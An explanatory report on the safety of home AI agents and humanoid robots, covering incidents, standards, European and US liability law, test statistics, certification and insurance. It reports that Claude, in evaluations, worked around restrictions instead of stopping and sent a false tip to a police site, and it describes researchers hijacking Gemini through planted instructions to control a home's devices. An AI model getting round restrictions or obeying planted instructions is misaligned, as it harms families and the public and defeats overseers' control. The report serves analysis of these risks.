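The hazards are easy to see, though. NEO weighs 66 pounds and can lift more than 150 pounds, according to Jang and colleagues. If it fell from standing without bending, it would hit the floor with roughly the energy of a 55-pound sack of cement dropped from three feet. 1X chose the low weight, soft body and cable-driven joints to make such accidents less harmful, which follows appliance engineers' practice of reducing hazards through design first. But cutting the power, which makes a faulty lamp safe, can make a two-legged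 robot fall over.

The closest thing to a recorded near miss is an allegation in a lawsuit. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company for dismissing him. He alleged that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull and that one had malfunctioned beside an employee and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The alleged malfunction happened at work rather than in a home.

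Simpler robots have caused minor injuries. In 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her.

### A wrong action on a correct instruction

An agent can also do harm when its owner asks for something reasonable. In 2016 an Arkansas father said his robot vacuum had run over a puppy's feces during its nightly cleaning and spread them through the house. The robot had followed its instruction exactly. Its maker, iRobot, told reporters that it often saw this happen.

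Heat is a more serious hazard. In 2019 The Verge reported that at least three owners of the June Oven, a countertop oven controlled by a phone app, had found that their ovens had turned on overnight and heated to 400 degrees Fahrenheit or more. The chief executive blamed users for touching the app by accident, but the company planned updates that would let owners turn off remote heating and, later, make the oven check whether it had food inside. Within a few months, the company went from blaming users to planning an automatic control, a change that took much longer with the electric iron. An AI assistant that can operate an oven could also turn it on by mistake if it misheard a request, though no AI model turned on the ovens in these cases.

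Evidence about agents that exceed their instructions comes mainly from outside the home. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case, an older, smaller version sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

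These cases involving Claude happened in tests and in the company's own work, not in homes. They still matter for homes because a household agent constantly meets restrictions, such as a spending limit, a locked medicine cabinet or an oven's child lock. An agent that treats these as obstacles would be dangerous even if it were sincerely trying to do what the family asked. Philadelphia's police also complained that it took two months for the false tip to be detected and reported to them. That delay is worrying because a family has far fewer means of checking its agents than the company had.

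### An action planted by an outsider

Strangers can now misuse a household machine without going to the house. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that in May 2024 strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities. They could drive the robots, watch through their cameras and talk through their speakers. A Minnesota lawyer and his family heard their robot shouting racial slurs, and one in Los Angeles chased its owner's dog. Nobody was physically hurt, but with the same access to a humanoid robot, the strangers could also have controlled its arms.

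Such attacks took over the machine itself. An outsider can also mislead the agent that operates the machine by planting instructions in something the agent reads. In August 2025 the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that they could do this to Google's Gemini in a Tel Aviv apartment, where they switched off the lights, opened the shutters and turned on the water heater. The residents had consented, and Google had already added defenses after the researchers warned it. No confirmed case of criminals using this method to operate someone's home is publicly known.

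Each device in the apartment worked properly. The water heater received a valid command from an assistant with permission to send it, so a test of the heater alone would have found no fault.

Researchers have paid less attention to these dangers than to collisions. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies published from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards or social effects.

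### Harm through conversation

In December 2021 a ten-year-old American girl asked Alexa for a challenge. It suggested pushing a phone charger halfway into an outlet and touching a penny to the exposed prongs, an idea it had found on a website. The girl's mother was in the room and intervened, and Amazon corrected the error. The danger came from Alexa's suggestion, and the charger and outlet could have passed every test in the electrical standards.

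AI toys have the same weakness, and their users are more trusting. The consumer group U.S. PIRG tested several for its 2025 report on toy safety and found that FoloToy's bear, Kumma, told testers where to find knives and matches, explained how to light a match and discussed sex in detail. FoloToy withdrew the bear, then put it back on sale after about a week, saying that it had improved the safeguards. The testers were adults who deliberately prolonged the conversations, so their results show what the toy could say to a child, but not how often it did. According to Chang, UBTech sells its companion robot only to adults, which avoids this problem, but a lonely adult could still come to depend on the robot.

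The most serious recorded case involved only software. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking with a chatbot on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, alleging that its design had made him dependent. They agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

### Which rules cover which danger

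Most rules for household machines deal with physical injury. The newer European laws also cover other harms, and several are only now taking effect.

| Rule | Edition or date | Physical injury | Wrong action | Outsider's action | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 60335-1, household appliances | Sixth edition, 2020 | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| ISO 13482, personal care robots | 2014 | Yes | If it could injure someone | No | No |
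| UL 3300, service and entertainment robots | 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting from September 11, 2026, the rest from December 11, 2027 | Only through poor security | No | Yes | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | January 20, 2027 | Yes, but it leaves out many home appliances | If it endangers people | Partly | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | December 9, 2026 | Yes | Damage to people, property or data | Yes, if a defect let it happen | Medically recognized psychological harm |
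| US product liability | Varies by state | Yes | Mainly physical harm | Unsettled | Unsettled |

### Standards for appliances and robots

IEC 60335 is the international family of standards for household appliances. Its first part sets general requirements for protection against shock, fire and moving parts, and further parts cover particular machines such as ovens and vacuum cleaners. The 2020 edition added requirements for appliances connected to public networks, so that a remote command or a software download does not undo the protection against injury. These requirements do not cover whether a command is sensible, so an oven that is turned on remotely at three in the morning passes if it heats safely.

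ISO 13482 is more relevant because it covers robots that help people directly, including mobile servants, and requires makers to treat incorrect decisions by the robot as a separate hazard. But it covers only bodily harm, such as a crushed hand, so a robot that lets in a burglar falls outside it. The 2014 edition also predates large language models and excludes toys. UL 3300, a joint American and Canadian standard, covers robots that serve, inform, teach or entertain, and deals mainly with fire, shock and mechanical injury.

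None of these standards fits a robot that has to keep moving to stay upright. Engineers have been writing an international standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, but it covers only industrial ones. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that makers expect humanoids to work without fences within 18 months, and that the standards for this are far from ready. Erikk Cass of iMerit told Koetsier that homes are especially hard because children, pets and clutter move about unpredictably in changing light. Cass also thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind makers of self-driving cars in collecting and learning from failures. His company sells data services for training AI, so he has a commercial reason to stress that lag.

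In November 2026 the South Korean manufacturer LG agreed with the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement to seek a pilot safety certification for its home robot CLOiD before putting it on sale. LG will also help the institute build its system for evaluating humanoids and develop the standards, according to *가전은 놓고 쓰지만 로봇은 돌아다닌다...LG전자, ‘안전 검증’ 나선다* (전, 2026). The minimum requirements may therefore end up suiting LG, a risk that also arose when Underwriters' Laboratories consulted manufacturers about its tests.

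### European law

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to nearly all products with software that connect to a network or another device. Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer has had 24 hours to warn the authorities once it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. From December 11, 2027, it must also design products to resist attack and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. The refrigerators with dangerous latches lasted about 15 years, and a household robot could also remain in use long after its security updates end.

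The act puts smart locks, home assistants and talking toys in a stricter class. Makers can assess these products themselves only if they fully follow approved European standards. Otherwise, an outside body must do the assessment. Separate EU rules for internet-connected radio equipment, in force since August 2025, require some basic security until the act's main duties begin. Even a perfectly secure assistant can misunderstand its owner or give a child bad advice, and neither set of rules deals with those errors.

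The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, has the strictest rules on AI. An independent body must assess any machine that relies on self-evolving, machine-learned behavior to keep people safe, for example by detecting someone in its path. But the regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that are already covered by EU rules for electrical or radio equipment. Robot lawn mowers generally count as machinery, while robot vacuum cleaners generally do not. It is unclear whether a humanoid that folds laundry would. If officials treat it as a household appliance, its AI would not need the independent assessment required in a warehouse, even if the robot works around small children.

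The new EU Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or on its own. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove only a defect, harm and a causal link between them. A court can presume the defect or the link if the technology makes either too hard to prove. It can also presume the defect if the company refuses to hand over evidence. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after the product is sold because the manufacturer failed to supply a security update.

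If a misled assistant unlocks the front door and a thief takes a laptop, the assistant's maker could owe the family for the laptop if a court finds the assistant defective. If the assistant sends $2,000 to the wrong account, the directive does not cover the loss because it is purely financial. The directive does cover medically recognized psychological harm, which could include some harm from a chatbot. It applies only after harm has occurred, whereas a new EU toy regulation will require manufacturers to consider children's mental health before they sell a connected toy, starting in August 2030.

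### Is AI software a product in the United States?

A robot is clearly a product under American law, so in most states a person injured by a defective one can rely on strict liability. The law is less clear about software that only speaks or advises. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had nearly died after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product, but remarked that software might be one if it fails to do what its designers intended. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that a program advising New Jersey judges on whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under the state's law.

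In Garcia's lawsuit, however, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed in May 2025. She treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app's design, such as the missing age checks, and not the ideas it expressed. The ruling came before any trial and does not bind other courts. The settlement ended the chance of an appeal that might have resolved whether such an app counts as a product.

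Her distinction is hard to apply to the girl with the penny. Alexa's suggestion was an expression of an idea, like the entry in the mushroom book, but letting the assistant pass unchecked challenges from any website to a child was a design decision. If the girl had been hurt, her family would probably have had no product liability claim over the suggestion itself, though they might have had a good one over the design.

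## Which safety mechanisms could work for home AI agents

Each mechanism that made appliances safer depended on some condition. Underwriters' Laboratories, for example, could judge a toaster from a few samples because the factory kept making the same toaster. If home AI agents don't meet a mechanism's condition, copying it could produce labels and insurance policies that do little to make the agents safer. The table ranks seven mechanisms by how well their conditions hold for home AI agents in late 2026. The ranking is a judgment, and the mechanisms in the middle are close.

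| Rank | Mechanism | What made it work for appliances | Does this hold for home agents? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Built-in limits | A simple device could stop the danger without the user's help | Yes for heat, force and spending, seldom for conversation |
| 2 | Counting harm | Someone collected reports from many homes | Agents can keep excellent records, but their makers hold them |
| 3 | Liability | Victims could trace an injury to a maker that could pay | Mostly, for physical injury |
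| 4 | Laboratory approval and follow-up inspection | Later goods matched the sample that passed | Yes for the hardware, but for the AI model only until the next update |
| 5 | Refusal of sale or connection | A few inspectors, shops and gas companies could enforce a standard | Online services have the power but lack a standard |
| 6 | Consumer tests | A few samples revealed the danger | Only for failures that are common or easy to provoke |
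| 7 | Insurance | Insurers paid for the harm, and most houses burned separately | Poorly, because one fault can reach every home at once |

### Limits outside the AI model

Fuses, thermostats and ground-fault interrupters each respond to a single measurement, without the user's help. Home agents can have similar protection wherever engineers can measure the danger. A maker can cap the force of a robot's arm, a timer can cut off an oven's heat, and a bank can cap what an assistant spends in a day. UL (2021), formerly Underwriters' Laboratories, advised the federal standards agency NIST that developers must consider such "hard limits" because AI systems may change their behavior more than designers or users realize.

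A built-in limit has to be separate from the AI model. If an oven's timer runs on a simple circuit that the model cannot alter, the timer still works after a software update, a misheard request or an attack on the model. Built-in limits rank first mainly because nobody has to predict what the model will do.

1X's light, soft robot already limits physical harm in this way. AIUC-1, a 2025 standard for AI agents that businesses use, applies a similar idea to information. Its safeguards include limiting an agent to the data its task requires, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. A family could likewise let a robot run the vacuum cleaner but not control the front door.

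The main objection is that many dangers depend on circumstances that no simple device can measure. A robot uses the same force to carry a knife to a cutting board as to carry it to a crib. Designers often deal with this by making the agent ask its owner before acting. Suppose an agent performs 50 acts a day and asks about one in 20, while one act in a million is dangerous. Even if it asks about every dangerous act, the owner would approve about 50,000 harmless requests over 55 years for each dangerous one. Hardly anyone would still be reading the requests by then, so asking for approval protects people little better than a warning label.

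It is safer to remove an ability the family can do without. An assistant that can lock the door but never unlock it cannot let in a burglar, whoever gives the command. But each limit makes the assistant less useful, and an owner who finds a limit annoying may turn that limit off, a risk that also arose with interrupters that tripped too often. Even with a limit on each home, the total damage can be large. A cap of $50 a day keeps each family's loss small, but the same fault in a million homes could still cost $50 million in one day.

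### Better records than any iron kept

A home agent can record the request, its software version, each command it gave, what its sensors detected and how many acts it performed. An iron left only a scorched board as evidence, so an insurance adjuster had to guess what had happened. An agent's records would also let researchers calculate the number of dangerous acts per million acts performed, whereas British researchers in the 1950s had to compare appliance fires with the amount of electricity sold.

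Such records would be especially useful while robots are rare. NEISS, the CPSC's hospital survey, needs about 1,200 injuries a year nationwide to produce a reliable estimate. If all 10,000 households that reserved a NEO had one, about one in eight would have to have a robot injury treated in an emergency room each year before NEISS could produce that estimate.

Existing counts of AI incidents have no matching measure of how much AI is used. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the Stanford AI Index's figure of 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 2024. That rise could reflect more use, more reporting or systems becoming more dangerous.

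Families reported fires to their insurers because they wanted to be paid. But the maker of a home agent usually holds the agent's records and has little reason to publish its failures. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that car crashes are hard to hide, whereas outsiders may never learn that an agent placed an unwanted order or sent money to the wrong account. By the same reasoning, a robot that breaks someone's arm will probably make the news, but an assistant that orders the wrong medicine may not.

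Schwarcz and Wolff want the law to require companies to report incidents. They praise California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, which makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards. But a small company that makes talking toys could easily fall outside it. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents modeled on aviation's safety reporting system, and considers it the cheapest of its four recommendations.

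Families could reasonably object that an agent's records show when they sleep and what their children say. A reporting rule could require much less, such as the software version, the total number of actions and the record of the few minutes before a dangerous one. But someone has to notice the dangerous action first. An agent that leaves an empty oven on all night may do no damage, so nobody reports it.

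### Suing over an agent's act

Liability depends mainly on being able to trace an injury to the machine that caused it. That is about as easy with a robot that breaks someone's arm as it was with an iron. The robot's records may also show whether its software or a remote operator moved it. But a company that expects lawsuits may keep fewer records, which would make injuries harder to count too.

Who should pay for harm is less clear. In *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (2024), Weil, Pistillo and colleagues identify four kinds of American liability that could apply. People and companies are liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Sellers of defective products are strictly liable, and so are people who carry out unusually dangerous activities. Employers are liable for harm their employees do at work, and courts might extend this rule to AI agents that act for a company or a user.

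If courts applied the employers' rule to users, even a careful family could owe money to a visitor hurt by its robot. That would reverse the change from *MacPherson* to *Greenman*, which moved the cost of injuries toward manufacturers. Weil and colleagues expect developers and providers to be liable in most cases where an agent fails or pursues a goal that conflicts with its user's. Users would be liable for misuse, or for relying on an agent to do something they should know it cannot do.

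The injured person may also have trouble showing a defect, because an agent that makes one dangerous mistake in a million acts is not obviously defective. A plaintiff would have a better case if the maker had left out a cheap limit on the arm's force. Built-in limits therefore help liability work, much as the thermostat made older irons look negligent.

The defendant must also be within a court's reach and able to pay. According to Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026), Chinese manufacturers made more than 97 percent of the roughly 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. A family outside China might have to sue an importer instead.

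Contracts can also shield the company that supplies the AI model. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a toy company paid OpenAI $20,000 in that period and then lost a $2 million lawsuit over an injured child, it could recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI. The child's family did not sign that contract and might sue OpenAI directly, but American courts have not settled whether such software is a product. CSIS adds that British law mostly does not treat AI as a product, so victims there have to prove negligence.

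Schwarcz and Wolff fear that more liability would lead companies to buy insurance and legal help instead of making their systems safer. After some computer break-ins, insurers supplied lawyers who discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful about insurance but accepts that this happens. Trout proposes requiring disclosure and making it clear who is liable. After American states made employers pay for workplace injuries in the 1910s, injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Factories changed in many other ways over those years, so the laws don't explain the whole decline, but they gave employers and their insurers a good reason to prevent accidents.

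### Three million tests

Underwriters' Laboratories tested a lamp switch by turning it on and off 6,000 times. A laboratory could also run an AI agent through many trials and count the dangerous acts. It can work out how many trials it needs with a short calculation.

Suppose every act has the same chance *p* of being dangerous, and the acts are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a dangerous act is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* clean trials the laboratory can be 95 percent confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, that limit is about 1 percent. To show that fewer than one in a million acts are dangerous, the laboratory needs about 3 million clean trials. If one dangerous act occurs during the test, the laboratory needs about 4.7 million trials in all.

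One robot doing a trial every minute, day and night, would take nearly six years to complete 3 million trials. A hundred robots could finish in three weeks, and software in a simulated house could be much faster.

If one act in a million were dangerous, a home with 50 acts a day would have a dangerous one about every 55 years. A family might accept that. But a million such homes would have 50 million acts a day, of which 50 would be dangerous. Many of these would hurt nobody, as when a robot leaves a pan on the stove and someone turns it off. To show that all the homes together would have fewer than one dangerous act a day, the laboratory would need about 150 million trials without a dangerous act.

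The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble what happens in homes. That is easier to ensure for a switch, which has two positions, than for an agent, which a family can ask for almost anything in a house where it was never tested. Three million trials of one request in one kitchen would reveal little about what the agent does in other homes.

UL told NIST that the usual method, a list of specific requirements, was "not practical" for autonomous products. Under UL 4600, its 2020 standard for these products, the maker must instead present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe under stated conditions. An independent expert reviews it. The standard lists known pitfalls and questions that the maker must consider. A safety case can cover hazards that no single test could, but it depends heavily on the reviewer's skill at finding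 gaps in the argument.

Attackers make the 3/*n* rule even less useful because they do not choose requests at random. A sentence that would appear once in ten million ordinary requests may mislead the agent every time an attacker sends it. Laboratories therefore also need *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. This resembles the old "worst treatment" test, but testers cannot try every sentence an attacker might send, whereas a motor can jam in only a limited number of ways. If the testers fail, the laboratory knows that the agent withstood that much effort, but it still cannot estimate how often an attack will succeed.

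### What an update does to the result

The 3 million trials apply only to the version of the agent that the laboratory tested. In the 1920s a manufacturer had to consult Underwriters' Laboratories before changing an approved product. The maker of an AI agent can update it in every home overnight. Retraining the model to fold towels better might also change how it handles knives. If the laboratory treated every monthly update as a new product, it would need 36 million clean trials a year.

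Earlier trial results are still useful if an update changes only the color of a light, but if it installs a new AI model, the maker would have to show why those results still apply. Banning updates would be worse, because the agent would keep security flaws that attackers already know about.

A company could instead send the update to a small group of homes first. If 10,000 homes received it, their agents would perform 3 million acts in six days. If the true rate were one dangerous act per million, those families should expect about three dangerous acts. This method is therefore reasonable only after laboratory tests, with built-in limits and someone checking the records. UL has published a safety standard for remote software updates, UL 5500.

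Follow-up inspection is easier for software in one respect, because an inspector can compare a robot's software exactly with the approved version, while a wire inspector could test only some of the coils. If the model runs on the company's computers, the inspector has to check those too.

Most certification so far covers the machine, which is useful but does not establish that a robot will make sensible decisions in a kitchen. UL's *Consumer and commercial robots* includes household and humanoid robots among the products it tests and certifies, and another UL information sheet offers checks of cybersecurity, radio interference and laser radiation. The international standard *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* states that it does not cover safety. In September 2025 the Chinese robot maker AiMOGA announced European certification for a humanoid's hardware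 and software. AAP's press release *AiMOGA Robot Achieves Full CE Certification for Humanoids* mentions the robot's structure, power supply, sensors and operating system.

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing an agent's decisions. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 requirements, an annual audit and technical retests every three months. The retests resemble the old factory visits, though an agent might change several times between them. The company applying decides which agent to submit and which of its tools and data the audit covers. A certificate could therefore cover an assistant that answers questions but not the version that controls a customer's oven. Outside auditors do part of the work; BSI, the British standards body, audits a company's policies and controls.

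Some states are also interested in private certifiers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) reports that Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five organizations to verify AI systems. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it. This gives companies a reason to seek a certificate, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

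### Who could refuse an unsafe agent

A gas company could keep an unapproved heater out of use by refusing to connect it. A household robot plugs into an ordinary outlet, so the electricity company can't block it this way. But many home agents depend on an online service. The maker of a voice assistant decides which locks and ovens the assistant can operate, and an AI company decides which toy makers can use its model. Either company could cut off a dangerous product in every home within a day, whereas a recall reaches only owners who hear about it and respond.

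Business customers already use their buying power this way. CSIS notes that they routinely turn away suppliers who cannot prove they have insurance. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe small AI companies that buy insurance to win contracts and must adopt safeguards to get it. Families do not negotiate such contracts, but a large retailer could demand a certificate on their behalf, as J. C. Penney did with appliances. At present it could ask for little beyond electrical, mechanical and security approvals, because no established standard covers an agent's behavior in the home.

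The companies with the power to refuse service would often be judging their rivals. Amazon and Google sell their own assistants and home devices, so either could exclude a competitor and cite safety as the reason, much as Radiant Burners accused the gas industry of doing. Published requirements and an outside referee, like the panel that compared refillable fuses with approved ones, would reduce this risk. Refusing service would not stop a robot that runs a downloaded model on its own computer. For robots that do rely on the service, a sudden cut-off could hurt someone who depends on the robot or make it drop what it is carrying, so it would be better to disable only the dangerous ability where possible.

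### What consumer testers can find

Consumers Union could test a few samples of a toaster from a shop and show that it shocked people. Dangerous actions by an AI agent may be much rarer. A tester who watches 1,000 ordinary actions and sees nothing dangerous can rule out only rates above about three in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that takes 50 actions a day could still do something dangerous about once a week.

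Testers do better when they look for failures, because a single one proves that the agent can fail. These tests can expose bad products without the maker's cooperation, as U.S. PIRG's tests of FoloToy's talking bear did, but they are much less useful for choosing between two agents that both seem safe.

A published rating can also go out of date when a software update changes the product. The toaster that Consumers Union rated in 1956 stayed the same after the magazine came out, but FoloToy changed its safeguards within about a week. Testers could publish the software version with each result and repeat a short set of tests after every update. A consumer group could afford this for a $99 toy, but it might have trouble buying even one $20,000 robot, just as Consumers Union had trouble buying expensive products in its first years.

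### Insurers and the Underwriters' Laboratories precedent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wants to revive the partnership between insurers and testers. It wrote a standard called AIUC-1, tests agents against it and sells insurance for damage they cause. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, said that agents that pass could get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). The company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Goldman, 2025) and had raised $40 million by September 2026 (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

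AIUC's founders cite Underwriters' Laboratories as a precedent. Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, writing with Cristian Trout, argue that insurers profit from measuring risk accurately and reducing it. They add that American car insurers set up a crash-testing institute in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted. All three have worked for AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison.

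Weil, a law professor, argues that Underwriters' Laboratories earned its authority while it answered to insurers, who paid for its mistakes. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks the system still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it could hurt, so they want strict tests.

Manufacturers' fees came to supply nearly all of the laboratory's income, so the insurers' money cannot have kept it honest, but fire insurance officers still controlled its board. The precedent is therefore stronger for having insurers control a laboratory than for having them fund it. It also mainly supports testing for harms that insurers pay for, and fire insurers paid for fires but not for electric shocks.

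Weil's point about buyers applies better to homes than to the frontier AI companies Weil discussed. A rogue model might attack a company that never bought it, but a household robot mostly endangers the family that owns it. However, families cannot see a flaw in an AI model, just as they could not see bad insulation in a toaster. Their wish for safe appliances had an effect because shops and inspectors asked for the safety label.

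AIUC combines jobs that the old system kept partly separate. Zeltser points out that it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while the company seeking certification chooses its own auditor. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The founders reply that AIUC would lose money if it certified bad agents, because it insures them. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. A young company may also care more about winning customers this year than about claims several years from now.

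### The lesson from cyber insurance

The best evidence against relying on insurers comes from cyber insurance, which covers losses from computer break-ins. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand it, hoping that insurers would make companies improve their security. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the market grew but did little to improve security. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its defenses saved little or nothing.

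Insurers relied on questionnaires because proper inspections were expensive and unpopular with customers. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but forget to turn it on for some old accounts. According to the security site Shostack + Friends Blog, insurers usually check the answers only after a claim and may then refuse to pay. In 2019 and 2020, insurers were surprised by a surge in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money.

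Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed to require certain protections. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication common. Trout also argues that even a crude premium rises as a company does more business, which discourages excessive risk. Insurers can also test an AI system cheaply before it has caused any losses, which they could not do with nuclear reactors.

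Testing can partly make up for missing accident records, as Trout argues, but insurers may not pay for it. Early fire insurers shared one laboratory, so none lost customers by being stricter. Cyber insurers instead competed for customers by making applications easy. AI insurers could avoid this by sharing a laboratory too, or by forming a nonprofit insurer owned by the AI companies it covers, which Trout prefers. Inspecting every home would cost too much, as it did with heating pads, so insurers of home agents would do best to examine each model once and insure its maker.

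### Why insurers are leaving AI out

Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI losses. CSIS reports that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies by April 2026. A standard exclusion for generative AI took effect that January, and in July the organization that writes the standard forms confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover for a claim merely because someone alleged that AI was involved.

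Insurers have not withdrawn completely from AI risks. A 2025 analysis reproduced by CSIS compares 14 AI risks across eight kinds of business insurance. Cover was unavailable in 90 of the 112 combinations, but ordinary liability policies still covered bodily injury and physical property damage. A robot maker could therefore still insure against the harms most like those old appliances caused.

Insurers can sometimes improve safety by refusing cover, as the threat of a refusal reportedly did at the Chicago World's Fair. But the fair's director of works knew what would satisfy the insurers, whereas a robot maker facing a general exclusion has no specific problem it can fix to get cover. A family may also not know that the maker has lost its insurance.

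Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because the same fault can appear in every home at once. Fires also spread between houses, but they did not start in every city on the same night. Suppose an insurer covers a million home robots, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10,000 of damage in a year. If the robots fail independently, the insurer can expect about 1,000 claims a year, costing $10 million, and only about 1,100 claims in a bad year. Now suppose all the robots use one AI model, and each year an update has a one in 1,000 chance of making them all fail. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer would owe nothing in almost every year and $10 billion in the year of a faulty update. Premiums that covered only the average cost would not be enough to pay those claims.

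Weil proposes making the developers of the most powerful AI models carry liability insurance, with the government or the developers jointly sharing losses too large for insurers. Weil answers the objection that nobody has the records to set a price by noting that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses. Trout adds that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected one serious incident in about 400 years of running a reactor, which was much closer to the actual rate than a government report's estimate of one in 20,000. A similar rule for robot makers would help ensure that people harmed by a failed startup's robots were paid. It would make robots safer only if insurers charged more for dangerous ones, and they might not, because premiums also depend on what juries award. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer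 roads* (2026) reports an underwriter's warning that driverless taxis may injure fewer people without costing insurers less in American courts.

In October 2026, the insurer Tokio Marine HCC International and the broker Adrian Flux launched what they describe as Britain's first home insurance policy for humanoid robots (Simms, 2026, *Top 100 Broker teams up with TMHCCI on first humanoid robot cover*). It covers theft of the robot, damage to or caused by the robot, and the owner's liability if it injures someone. It also covers the cost of recovering the robot or safely disabling it after a sudden malfunction, which could matter if a heavy machine gets stuck on the stairs.

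The insurer's parent group, Tokio Marine, is also on CSIS's list of companies seeking to exclude AI from American business policies. That is compatible with covering home robots, since a policy for one home limits what the insurer can lose there, and Beinsure doesn't expect humanoids to reach British homes until 2027. With so few robots to cover, the policy is weak evidence that anyone can price the risk. But once claims arrive, the insurer will have its own record of which robots cause damage and a financial reason to ask their makers why.
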